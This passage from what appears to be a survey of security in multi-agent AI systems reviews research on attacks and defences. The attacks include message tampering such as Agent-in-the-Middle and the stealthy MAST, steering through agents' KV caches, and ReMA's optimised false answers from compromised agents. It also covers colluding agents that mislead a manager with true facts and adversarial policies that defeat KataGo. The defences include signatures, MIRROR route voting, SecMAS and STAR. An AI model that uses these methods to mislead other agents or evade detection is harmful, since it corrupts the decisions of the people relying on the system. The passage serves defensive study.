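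No official code for the attack is public, so Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, had to rebuild it from the description in order to test a defence. Their success rates differ sharply from the originals:

| Targeted attack | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU, AutoGen:** He and colleagues (biology) | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| **MMLU, AutoGen:** Lun and colleagues (science and maths) | 20.1% | 57.9% | 83.7% | 78.2% |
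| **MMLU, Camel:** He and colleagues (biology) | 81.7% | 48.7% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| **MMLU, Camel:** Lun and colleagues (science and maths) | 89.8% | 1.4% | 26.6% | 3.1% |
| **HumanEval, AutoGen:** He and colleagues | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| **HumanEval, AutoGen:** Lun and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **HumanEval, Camel:** He and colleagues | 97.6% | 94.7% | 96.2% | 76.5% |
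| **HumanEval, Camel:** Lun and colleagues | 59.1% | 37.8% | 22.0% | 29.0% |

In AutoGen, the chain went from the most vulnerable structure on MMLU to the least. It is hard to say why, because the two studies differed in several ways. Lun and colleagues used a different model (Gemma 4 31B) and different questions. Their attacker copied the format of each message it replaced so that the altered version wouldn't crash the receiving software. They counted an attack as successful whenever it made the final output incorrect. They describe their baseline figures as only indicative.

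*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a third version of the attack on Llama 3.1 70B. On biology questions, the structures ranked in the original order again, with 71.5% in a chain, 57.8% in an open discussion and 47.6% in a hierarchy. All three studies found that agents often act on altered messages. Their results aren't a good reason to choose one structure as safer, since the ranking can reverse with the model and the details of the attack.

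### Tampering over many rounds

An instruction that claims authority and demands obedience is easy to notice if anyone is looking. Yan and colleagues designed an attack called MAST to be harder to spot. Their attacker controls some of the links between agents and watches them for a long time, so it can spread the damage over many small changes and leave some messages unchanged.

Yan and colleagues trained a small language model to plan these changes. The model proposed several possible next steps, each consisting of an agent to mislead and a way to do it. A simulation applied each step, and a second model estimated how far it would push the system off course. The training software explored the more promising sequences further using Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead method common in game-playing programs. It then took pairs of steps that started from the same situation but had clearly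 different scores, and adjusted the planning model to prefer the better-scoring step. Each of the three training rounds produced about 20,000 pairs.

When the attack runs, the planner either picks a step or decides to do nothing. The attacker then rewrites the message within two limits. The new subject, verb and object must have an average similarity in meaning to the originals of at least 0.80, and the whole message must have a similarity above 0.92. Software measures both by turning text into lists of numbers and comparing their directions, with an exact match scoring 1.

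To measure stealth, Yan and colleagues had another model inspect every message for signs of tampering. On research tasks that agents discussed as equals, MAST succeeded 88.3% of the time with a stealth score of 81.5%, while the targeted Agent-in-the-Middle attack succeeded 76.5% of the time with a stealth score of 36.1%. Removing MAST's training lowered its success rate on the benchmark that includes these tasks from 90.2% to 31.9%, and removing the limit on changes in meaning lowered its stealth score from 78.6% to 53.6%.

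The stealth comparison is more convincing than the success comparison. MAST's planner chooses its own goal for each task, and the attack succeeds if that goal appears in the final output, so the planner can pick goals that are easy to reach. The older attack had fixed goals, and Yan and colleagues averaged its results over all three levels of persuasiveness instead of using the strongest.

In the purchasing system, an attacker could use a simpler method. Changing only the digits of an account number in a summary would probably satisfy both similarity limits, and the change would be hard to catch by reading the message. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, observe that agents treat all incoming messages alike, and propose scoring each one for accuracy, consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and quality of language. A false account number fails only on accuracy. Since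 the message doesn't contain the true number, the manager would have to compare the number it received with a record obtained some other way.

### Agents that exchange internal states

In some newer systems, agents pass each other their KV caches instead of readable messages. A KV cache holds numbers, called keys and values, that a language model computes for each piece of text it processes and stores so that it can refer back without repeating the computation. Passing the cache directly means that one agent doesn't have to write out its reasoning and the next doesn't have to read it back in.

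Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, attacked a system of this kind with four agents: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judge. They ran it on the same problems with and without a malicious text instruction, and kept the problems it got wrong only with the instruction. They compared the internal states from each pair of runs and extracted a direction, a pattern of numerical change that tended to accompany failure. They then added this pattern to the internal states during runs with no malicious text.

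Without an attack, the system solved 87.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. When Wang and colleagues altered one of the handoffs between agents, using a direction found by a standard statistical method, accuracy fell to between 43.4% and 49.6%. Using the same method on the states inside a single agent did much less damage and left accuracy between 69.3% and 87.3%. Altering the handoffs with a direction trained to produce wrong answers lowered accuracy much further, to between 2.7% and 19.5%. Random changes to the handoffs, at the same strength as the statistical ones, left accuracy between 72% and 90%, so the damage wasn't just due to added noise.

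These figures come from the strongest settings Wang and colleagues found that kept the outputs well formed. Accuracy averaged 74.0% across all valid settings of the statistical attack that changed both keys and values. The attack was also untargeted.

Changing the caches requires much more access than rewriting text. The attacker must be able to read saved internal states and change new ones while the system runs. Wang and colleagues suggest the attacker could be an intruder in the infrastructure that serves the model, or a supplier of the software that stores and moves the caches. Someone who controlled the whole server could alter the agents' outputs instead. Changing the caches makes sense for an attacker who can reach only the cache software, or who expects the company to inspect the text.

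A company can inspect the caches too. Wang and colleagues built a detector that learns the normal size of the internal states at each layer of the model, without any information about the attack. It caught 85% of the statistical attacks on keys and values at the lowest strength and 94% at twice that strength, with false alarms on about 4% of normal runs. It caught only 12% of changes inside a single agent, even at four times the lowest strength.

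### Who can change a message in transit

He and colleagues justify their attacker on the grounds that agents may run on different servers and communicate over networks that are open to eavesdropping. The systems they tested don't normally work this way. Yan and colleagues note that frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly run inside a single program, where agents pass messages through ordinary function calls. An attacker would have to break into the program to alter those messages, and could then also change the agents' instructions or tool calls. The high success rates in MetaGPT therefore show that its agents are easy to mislead, but not that an outsider could intercept their messages.

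The attack is more plausible if the agents run in different places. Even then, Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind secure websites, stops someone who has only tapped the network. The two ends of a connection agree on secret keys, so anyone in between sees only scrambled data and can't change it without being detected. The sender has to check the receiver's certificate, or it might set up a secure connection with an impostor.

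TLS protects a message only as far as the end of the connection, which is often not the other agent. A company may route its traffic through a gateway that decrypts each message, checks it against company rules and sends it on over a new encrypted connection. Whoever controls the gateway can change the message before it is sent on. *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) lists other intermediaries that can read messages this way, including message brokers, hosting providers and the platforms that run the agents. The realistic attacker is therefore an intruder in one of these services or a dishonest employee of the firm that runs it.

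Agent2Agent (A2A), a widely used protocol for communication between agents, relies on this kind of connection-by-connection security. The A2A specification requires encryption in production and recommends that clients check certificates. According to A2A's guide for companies, messages carry no information about who sent them, because identity is established for the connection instead. The same guide highly recommends API management software for agents that outsiders can reach. This software enforces rules and directs traffic centrally, so it typically decrypts the messages. Using it gives a company more control over its traffic, but also creates a point where an attacker could rewrite messages.

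A2A supports optional signatures on the Agent Card, a file that lists an agent's address, skills and login requirements. AG2's *Card Signing*, documentation for another agent framework, explains that an attacker who substitutes a false card can direct a client's calls to a different host. This would put the attacker in the path of the messages without breaking into any gateway. A signature lets the client detect a changed card but doesn't protect the messages that follow. The client must also decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key, as Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0*.

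### What end-to-end signatures would add

A sender can protect a message from tampering by intermediaries by signing it with a private key that only the sender holds. The receiver uses the matching public key to check the signature, which is invalid if anyone has changed the message. The reader could sign its summaries, just as the payment agent could sign its transfer orders. The gateway could still read the summaries, but the manager would reject any that the gateway had altered.

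*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that communication between agents typically lacks cryptographic authentication, which allows malicious instructions to pass as legitimate tasks. Chapman proposes an extension to A2A that would sign each message and encrypt it from one agent to the other. Intermediaries would learn only who was communicating, when, and how much. Each message would carry a unique identifier, so the receiver could reject repeats, and could also carry an expiry time. The signature would remain valid as evidence after the conversation ended. If the supplier in the purchasing example had its own agent, the company could prove that this agent had sent the false account number without relying on either firm's logs.

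Chapman's proposal is an individual draft, not an internet standard. AGNTCY's *A2A over SLIM* describes another experimental option with end-to-end encryption and confirms that A2A's default connections encrypt only the channel.

Signatures don't stop a gateway from blocking messages or a compromised agent from signing false ones. The receiver also needs a reliable way to learn the sender's public key, and someone has to issue, store and replace the private keys. Lun and colleagues consider this a heavy burden for agents run by separate organisations, especially since agent software tends to leak information from its context.

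### Sending the same message over several routes

MIRROR, the defence that Lun and colleagues propose, detects altered messages without keys. The sender transmits each message over several routes, such as different gateways or brokers, and the receiver accepts the version that arrives over a majority of them.

The agent writes its message once. The software fixes the message's exact bytes, then computes a digest, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes if the message does. Of the k routes, where k is odd, slightly more than half carry the message and its digest, and the rest carry only the digest. The receiver accepts a message if more than k/2 routes deliver the same digest and at least one of them delivers a message that matches it.

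With k = 5, three routes carry the full message and two carry only the digest. Suppose an attacker controls two of the full routes and changes the account number on both. The attacker can compute a correct digest for the altered message, because this requires no secret. The receiver then gets two votes for the altered version and three for the original, so it takes the original from the remaining full route. If the attacker controls a third route, the altered version gets the majority and the receiver accepts the false number.

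Routes that fail by accident count against the same margin. If the attacker controls two routes and an honest one times out, the original and altered versions get two votes each. Neither reaches the required three, so the receiver rejects the message, which delays the payment but doesn't send it to the wrong account.

The protection depends on how many routes an attacker can gain from one break-in. Five routes through a single provider offer no protection against an intruder at that provider, who controls all five votes. If the company splits the routes two, two and one among three providers, an intruder at any one of them controls at most two votes and would have to break into a second provider to win. Lun and colleagues derive the rule that no provider, region or administrative authority should carry a majority of the routes, and a company can check this in advance.

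The rule's effectiveness depends on how well the company knows its suppliers. Two providers may rent capacity from the same third firm, so one break-in there could affect both. If all five routes pass through the company's own gateway before reaching the manager, an intruder in that gateway can change every copy.

### How well MIRROR worked

In tests with five routes, the attack never succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two routes, and always succeeded when the attacker controlled three or more. Lun and colleagues say this follows from the design and mainly confirms that they implemented it correctly. Below the threshold, MIRROR also kept the success rate at 0% in AutoGen and Camel with all four structures, and in MetaGPT running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

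Lun and colleagues compared MIRROR with a language model that judges whether each message looks safe. In AutoGen and Camel, the judge reduced the attack's average success rate to 0.4% or less. In Camel, it also blocked 10.2% of harmless outputs on MMLU, 40.9% on HumanEval and 44.2% on MBPP. It blocked no harmless outputs in AutoGen, so the rate of false alarms seems to depend heavily on the format of the messages. In the MetaGPT test, the judge stopped only some of the attacks and used 35 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as the undefended system. MIRROR used no extra tokens, since no model has to read the copies. It needs more bandwidth and may slow messages down, but Lun and colleagues didn't measure the delay.

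The tests did not examine the main assumption, that providers are independent enough to confine an attacker to a minority of routes. All the routes ran as parallel requests within one program and shared a single backend, so by the paper's rule they counted as one provider. The 0% figure shows that the vote works when the attacker is confined to a minority of routes, but not how often real providers would meet that condition. The tests also included no attacker who exploited the way MIRROR fixes the bytes of a message, which Lun and colleagues consider the most promising line of attack. Like signatures, MIRROR relies on the sending and receiving agents being honest.

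Lun and colleagues didn't test MIRROR against signatures, but they acknowledge that signatures give a stronger guarantee, because a signature reveals tampering even when a message takes a single route. They recommend signatures wherever a system for managing keys already exists. MIRROR also has a drawback for confidential messages, because the two-two-one split sends the three full copies through at least two providers, each of which can read the contents. To hide its prices from those providers, a company would have to encrypt the messages between its agents. The agents would then need keys after all, and could use them to detect altered messages without a vote.

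## An attacker who controls some of the agents that report to a manager

Signatures and extra routes don't help against an attacker who controls the agent that writes the message. Wang, Chen and Gong examine this attacker in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*. In their systems, the manager gives each subtask to a group of agents with the same role. The agents answer independently, and the manager combines their answers using a fixed procedure called the aggregation rule. The attacker chooses the answers of a few agents but can't change the other agents' answers or the rule.

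The attacker may be an outside developer that supplied some of the company's agents. It may be a dishonest organisation in a system that several organisations share, and then all of its agents are malicious. Or it may have broken into the computers that run honest agents. The defence below works only if honest agents outnumber malicious ones in each group, and a single break-in could violate that condition. For example, if a company runs ten agents on one server, an intruder on that server controls all ten. Malicious agents are more likely to be a minority when the agents in a group come from different developers and run on separate machines.

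*MaMa*, a method for designing safe agent systems, also assumes an attacker who takes direct control of a few agents. *MaMa* argues that a system able to withstand this will probably withstand accidents and weaker attacks too. That doesn't follow for a weak attack that reaches every agent, such as a misleading email they all read.

### What the attacker knows

Wang, Chen and Gong give the attacker full knowledge of the agents it controls, including their models, prompts and subtasks. They vary whether it also knows the honest agents' answers, the aggregation rule, and the language model the manager uses to apply the rule.

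A developer might publish the rule and the model to be transparent. Seeing the honest agents' answers is harder because the attacker would, for example, need access to the channels between the agents and the manager, and would have to wait for the honest agents to answer before its own agents replied. Wang, Chen and Gong call an attacker who can't see those answers more practical.

### How the attack works

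Their attack, ReMA (response manipulation attack), improves the malicious answers by trial and error against a copy of the manager. Let R be all the answers the manager receives for a subtask, R′ the malicious ones among them, and A(R) the combined answer. In an untargeted attack, the attacker chooses R′ to minimise

Pr(A(R) = y*),

where y* is the correct answer. In a targeted attack, it chooses R′ to maximise

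Pr(A(R) = y_target),

where y_target is the answer the attacker wants.

The attacker ultimately cares about the solution to the whole task. This also depends on subtasks that went to groups with no malicious agents, which the attacker can neither see nor influence, so ReMA attacks one subtask at a time. In a targeted attack, the attacker first works out which answer to the subtask would best lead the manager to the desired solution. It then proceeds in four steps:

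1. A language model writes several candidate sets of answers, with one answer for each malicious agent. Some answers openly instruct the manager, while others contain a plausible but wrong argument.
2. The attacker adds the honest answers to each set and runs its copy of the manager on the result.
3. A second model, the critic, scores each set from 0 to 10 by how well the combined answer meets the attacker's goal, and explains what worked and what didn't.
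4. The attacker keeps the best sets, has the first model revise them in response to the criticism, and returns to step 2.

In the tests, the attacker started with four sets, kept the best two in each round and made four revisions of each, for a total of 116 sets per subtask over 15 rounds. The attacker can't start until it knows the subtask, so a manager that set a short deadline would leave time for fewer rounds. In an untargeted attack, the critic also compares each result with the correct answer. The critic had this answer in the tests, but a real attacker would have to work it out.

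An attacker who can't see the honest agents' answers has its own agents answer the subtask and uses those answers instead. If it doesn't know the rule, it tries a different rule every three rounds, then picks the set that does best on average. If it doesn't know the manager's model, it tests each set on several models.

### How often it succeeded

Wang, Chen and Gong generated 500 education, finance, healthcare, law and news tasks with known solutions. Each system had a manager and four groups of ten agents, which ran on a random mix of six models. The attacker controlled two agents in one group.

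They compared several aggregation rules. In the simplest, the manager's model summarises all the answers. DeSummary does the same after a filter removes answers that look like prompt injections. In DecentLLMs, several models score each answer and the manager takes the highest-scoring one. Another rule picks the answer whose agent reports the most confidence, which a malicious agent can exploit by always claiming to be certain.

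ReMA's success rate reached 100% in some settings. The table gives the rates for untargeted attacks on two of the rules, averaged over the five fields:

| | Attacker sees honest answers | Attacker doesn't see them |
|---|---|---|
| **DecentLLMs:** rule and manager's model known | 92% | 87% |
| **DecentLLMs:** only manager's model known | 52% | 51% |
| **DeSummary:** only rule known | 82% | 68% |
| **DeSummary:** neither known | 61% | 47% |

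Hiding the honest answers from the attacker lowered the success rate by about 15 percentage points at most, and made almost no difference in one of these cases. Hiding the rule lowered it by 20 to 40 points. Targeted attacks succeeded somewhat less often, averaging 83% against DecentLLMs when the attacker knew everything.

Keeping the rule secret therefore helps, but an attacker who knew none of the three things still succeeded about half the time against DecentLLMs. These figures may overstate what an attacker without that knowledge could do, because its guesses came from the same short lists of rules and models that the researchers used to build the systems. A company with an unusual rule might be harder to attack.

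The older attacks succeeded much less often. A version of the Agent-in-the-Middle attack, which writes its false answers without testing them first, succeeded in 7% to 15% of untargeted attempts against DecentLLMs. A developer who tested only against that attack would have thought the rule fairly safe.

### Choosing the answer that most others resemble

Wang, Chen and Gong's defence, SecMAS, is an aggregation rule that compares the agents' answers with each other instead of judging them one by one. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the manager computes the cosine similarity (from −1 to 1) of every pair.

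Suppose a group has m agents, and the company expects at most f of them to be malicious. Each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the m − f − 2 other answers most similar to it. The manager takes the answer with the highest score. The method adapts a rule that Blanchard and others proposed in 2017 for combining numerical updates from many computers that train a model together.

In the tests, ReMA succeeded against SecMAS at most 2% of the time, even when the attacker knew everything and tuned its answers to the rule. The success rate stayed very low when three of ten agents were malicious. With no attack, SecMAS was about as accurate as the other rules. It became vulnerable when the company underestimated the number of malicious agents, setting f to 1 when there were two. Wang, Chen and Gong therefore suggest setting f to m/2 − 1, which is 4 for a group of ten.

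An example with a small group shows why the number of agents matters. Suppose the purchasing company uses five readers instead of one and asks each whether a supplier has changed its bank account. Three honest readers say it hasn't, in slightly different words. Two malicious readers say it has, in identical words. Suppose the similarity is 0.95 between any two honest answers, 0.60 between an honest answer and a false one, and 1 between the two false ones.

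With m = 5 and f = 2, each answer has only one neighbour. The honest answers score 0.95 and the false ones score 1, so the manager accepts a false answer even though most of the readers are honest. Adding an honest sixth reader gives each answer two neighbours. The honest answers then score 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90 and the false ones 1 + 0.60 = 1.60, so the manager accepts an honest answer.

The sixth reader helps because, with f malicious agents in a group, a false answer can have at most f − 1 malicious neighbours. If it is compared with more neighbours than that, at least one is honest, and the false answer can be selected only if it resembles the honest one. Guaranteeing an honest neighbour requires a group size m of at least 2f + 2, so honest agents must outnumber malicious ones by at least two in every group. Wang, Chen and Gong describe the condition more loosely, as malicious agents being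 a minority.

### What the guarantee covers

When this condition holds, SecMAS has a mathematical guarantee. If every honest answer has a similarity of more than 1 − ε to the correct answer, the chosen answer has a similarity of more than 1 − C²ε, where

C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1)).

The theorem also assumes that honest answers are rarely far from the correct one. The guarantee holds with probability greater than 1 − m·exp(−ε²/2σ²), where σ measures how widely the honest answers scatter.

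With ten agents and f = 2, C² is about 10.2. If every honest answer has a similarity above 0.95 to the correct one, the chosen answer's similarity is above 0.49. If the honest answers are only above 0.80, the bound falls below −1, the lowest possible similarity, so it guarantees nothing. In the tests without an attack, the systems' final solutions averaged a similarity of about 0.78 to the correct ones. Answers to single subtasks may have been closer, but the main evidence for SecMAS is its performance in the tests rather than the theorem.

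The guarantee is also about similarity, and a wrong answer can be very similar to a correct one. If a malicious reader copies the usual wording of an honest summary but changes two digits of the account number, the false summary's embedding will probably be close to the honest ones, and it could well get the highest score. The targeted attacks didn't test this, because their false solutions had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the correct ones. In the untargeted attacks, the critic gave higher scores to results further from the correct answer, which steered the attacker away from small changes. For payments, it would be safer to have each reader return the account number in a separate field and to accept only a number that a majority report exactly.

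### Honest agents that make the same mistake

SecMAS and majority voting both rely on honest agents usually being right. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes faulty agents from adversarial ones, but a wrong answer counts the same whether the agent that gave it is malicious or mistaken.

Mistakes do more damage when agents make the same ones. Suppose each of five honest readers misreads 10% of invoices. If their errors are independent, at least three misread the same invoice about 0.9% of the time. If all five run on the same model and always misread the same invoices, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. SecMAS would give these wrong answers a high score because the readers agree.

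An attacker could exploit this by finding a type of invoice that the shared model misreads. It might not need to control any agents. If it did need some, they could repeat the honest readers' mistake. Wang, Chen and Gong acknowledge that the guarantee may fail when honest agents perform poorly. They also found that attacks on the rules they compared succeeded less often as the number of different models in the system rose from two to eight. Using several models makes shared errors less likely but can't rule them out, since models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text.

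### Byzantine fault tolerance

Computer scientists call a member of a group Byzantine if it may fail in any way, including by telling different members different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in 1982 that if members can't sign their messages, they can be sure of reaching agreement only when fewer than a third of them are Byzantine.

The smallest impossible case has a commander and two lieutenants, one of the three being a traitor. If one lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, and the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat", the first can't tell which of them is lying. A fourth party would provide a deciding vote. Signatures remove the one-third limit in this problem, because the other lieutenant can't forge an order from the commander.

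A trusted manager makes the problem easier because all the answers go to one place, so a malicious agent gains nothing by telling different agents different things. If all honest agents give exactly the same answer, the manager can identify it by majority vote as long as more than half of the agents are honest. Voting over message routes works this way because every unaltered copy of a message is identical.

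Answers in ordinary language break the assumption that honest agents produce identical outputs. Two honest agents may phrase the same conclusion differently, and so may one agent on two attempts. The manager then has to decide which answers agree. SecMAS does this with a similarity measure, which an attacker can try to exploit. Chu concludes that the classical guarantees don't apply to language-model agents, because their outputs vary and their reasoning is hard to verify. Chu also points out that the number of malicious agents may grow as an attack spreads, while the classical theory assumes a fixed limit. A third objection, that agents may turn malicious gradually, is weaker because the classical protocols tolerate any behaviour from a limited number of components.

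Without a manager, the agents must agree among themselves. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each honest agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these numbers within 50 rounds. With no malicious agents, groups running on two small Qwen3 models succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Ordinary software could solve this version of the task in one round by having every agent adopt the smallest number.

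The larger of the two models succeeded 75.4% of the time when it wasn't told about malicious agents and 59.1% when it was told there might be some. Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to groups of eight honest ones. The groups agreed much less often, mostly because they ran out of time. They seldom settled on an invalid result. However, the malicious agents were told to prevent agreement, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have steered the group towards a number they chose.

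### When a role has only one agent

If a group contains a single agent, the manager has nothing to compare its answer with. Wang, Chen and Gong found that ReMA succeeded every time in this case. The original purchasing system has this weakness because it has only one reader. The company could add readers, but protecting against two malicious ones would take at least six, at six times the cost of reading each email. An independent record of the account number would protect the payment no matter how many readers the attacker controlled.

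An early study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), found a different form of the same weakness. The researchers put one faulty agent at a time into six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors or inserted errors directly into its messages. Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in groups of equals and 5.5% in hierarchies. In the hierarchies, a higher-level agent saw several answers to the same subtask, while in a chain such as MetaGPT, a single engineer agent wrote the code. Duplicated work may therefore explain the difference better than the shape of the system does.

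Performance also fell more in programming (22.6%) than in translation (4.7%), where a small error is less likely to spoil the whole result. In a few cases, the errors improved performance. Huang and colleagues proposed telling agents to challenge each other's messages and adding an inspector to correct the messages. Together, these remedies recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two weakest systems.

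Neither the ranking of structures nor the remedies held up well against deliberate attacks. In *PropGuard*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed malicious instructions in some agents' inputs and measured similar attack success rates on common-sense questions in a chain (52.0%), a tree (50.0%) and a star (56.3%). Adding an inspector to the tree raised the rate to 62.0%, but in the chain an inspector lowered the success rate of attacks using false tool results from 44.0% to 18.3%.

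### Malicious agents that cooperate

ReMA plans all the malicious answers together, but the agents in a group never see each other's answers. When agents discuss a question before answering, malicious agents can also support each other's arguments. *GroupGuard* (2026) lists tactics such as endorsing one another in a circle, directing their questions at one honest agent, and excluding an agent from the group.

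Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, measured how much cooperation helps malicious agents. Their agents discussed multiple-choice questions over several rounds and then voted. Each malicious agent read its allies' latest answers, and a language model judged whether those answers were persuasive. If they were, the agent endorsed them to create a false impression of consensus. Otherwise, it introduced a new argument.

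On MMLU, cooperation raised the attack's success rate from 43.75% to 59.00% when the agents ran on GPT-5-Nano. It made less difference with Qwen-Plus (21.50% to 24.25%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (66.00% to 69.00%). The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, so the benefit of cooperation seems to depend heavily on the model.

Luo and colleagues also propose a defence, STAR, in which a language model checks every sentence for factual errors and gives a confidence score for each judgement. STAR adds up the scores for the sentences by an agent that were judged false. If the total passes a threshold, STAR corrects those sentences before other agents read them and excludes the agent from the final vote. With GPT-5-Nano on MMLU, this raised the group's accuracy under a cooperative attack from 39.25% to 80.00%.

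The checker can correct a false statement about biology, but it would need the company's records to catch a false account number. It may also miss an attack made only of true statements. *Lying with Truths* (2026) describes colluding agents that select and order accurate facts so that whoever reads them infers a false cause. In the purchasing system, two malicious readers could truthfully report that a supplier had moved offices and that its last payment had bounced, and the manager might conclude that the supplier had a new account.

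## An attacker who acts in the shared environment or disturbs sensors

An outsider who can't tamper with an agent's actions, messages or software may still influence what the agent sees. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car, and a trader can place orders that rival trading programs will read in the market data. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this kind of influence is enough to defeat a well-trained agent. The attacker plays against the victim and learns a way of behaving, called an adversarial policy, that makes the victim choose badly.

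### Opponents that win by behaving oddly

The victims were simulated robots that earlier researchers had trained for contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty shootouts. They had learned by self-play against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The attacker controls one victim's opponent. It can play unlimited practice games and observe the victim's actions, but it can't see the victim's weights.

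The victim's policy stays fixed throughout, which makes the attacker's task much easier. In a Markov game, an agent normally has to adapt to others that are adapting to it. A victim that never changes is just another part of the environment. If π(b|s) is the probability that the victim takes action b in state s, and T(s′|s, a, b) is the probability that the game moves to state s′ when the attacker takes action a, then the attacker faces

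T′(s′|s, a) = Σ_b π(b|s) T(s′|s, a, b).

Training an adversary against a fixed victim is an ordinary single-agent learning problem that standard methods can solve. It took about eight hours on four processor cores and used less than 3% as many time steps as training the victim. Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it.

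In one contest, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normally trained blocker won 47% of the games, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the games, so strange behaviour alone doesn't explain the adversary's wins. Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's input with a typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary. Against the normal blocker, blinding raised the runner's losses from 47% to 78% of games. The attack therefore works through an input that the runner needs to play well against a normal blocker.

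The attack was weaker in other contests. A sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead. It beat one victim 88% of the time, but did worse than normal opponents against two others, at 62% and 45%. The attack had much less success with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are easier to confuse when the opponent's position takes more numbers to describe (24 for the two-legged robots, 15 for the four-legged ones). Four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

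Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runner and found a new adversary that won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary tripped the runner by lying in its way, so the retraining may have removed the confusion and left a more ordinary weakness. Retraining also made the runner worse against normal blockers. A runner retrained only against the adversary forgot how to play them, and one retrained against both lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time, up from 48%.

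### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were clumsier than people, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches possible continuations, and it plays better the more positions it examines. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move.

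The attacker can only make legal moves. It has grey-box knowledge, meaning it can run KataGo's network on any position but can't read its weights. Like the robot adversaries, it learns from games against a fixed victim. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a normal Go program assumes its opponent plays as it does. It starts against an early, weak version of KataGo and moves on to a stronger one whenever it wins often enough.

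The first attack exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It led KataGo to pass while behind on points and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attack lost all 1,000 games that followed.

Training a new adversary against the protected version produced a different attack, called the cyclic attack, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, when a single move takes more than an hour on good home hardware. Amateurs beat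 the adversary, and training it took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

### Repairing KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other repairs. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the fault lay in KataGo's design.

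| Repair | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyclic positions in training, May 2023** | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| **The same, December 2023** | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| **The same, December 2023** | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| **The same, with newer attacks added, May 2024** | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | Cyclic, continued from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
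| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| **Vision transformer** | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. Nearly all the other successful attacks were variations on the ring. To a human, the variations are minor and equally easy to defend against, but a version of KataGo that had learned to handle one could still lose to another.

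The repairs did make attacks harder. The separately trained attack on the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. They also suggest updating the victim while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, so that the attacker has no fixed target.

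An attacker who can't practise against the victim is much less likely to win. When Wang and colleagues used the KataGo adversary unchanged against two other superhuman programs, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring strategy by studying the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. Others later used the strategy to beat several more programs. The researchers needed KataGo's network to discover the weakness, but after that, anyone who could play a game could exploit it.

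### A teammate that misleads the rest

The attacker can be a member of a cooperative team. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who controls one agent and can't alter what the others observe or do. The attacker could be a participant who joined legitimately, such as the owner of one car on a shared road, or an intruder who has hijacked one robot.

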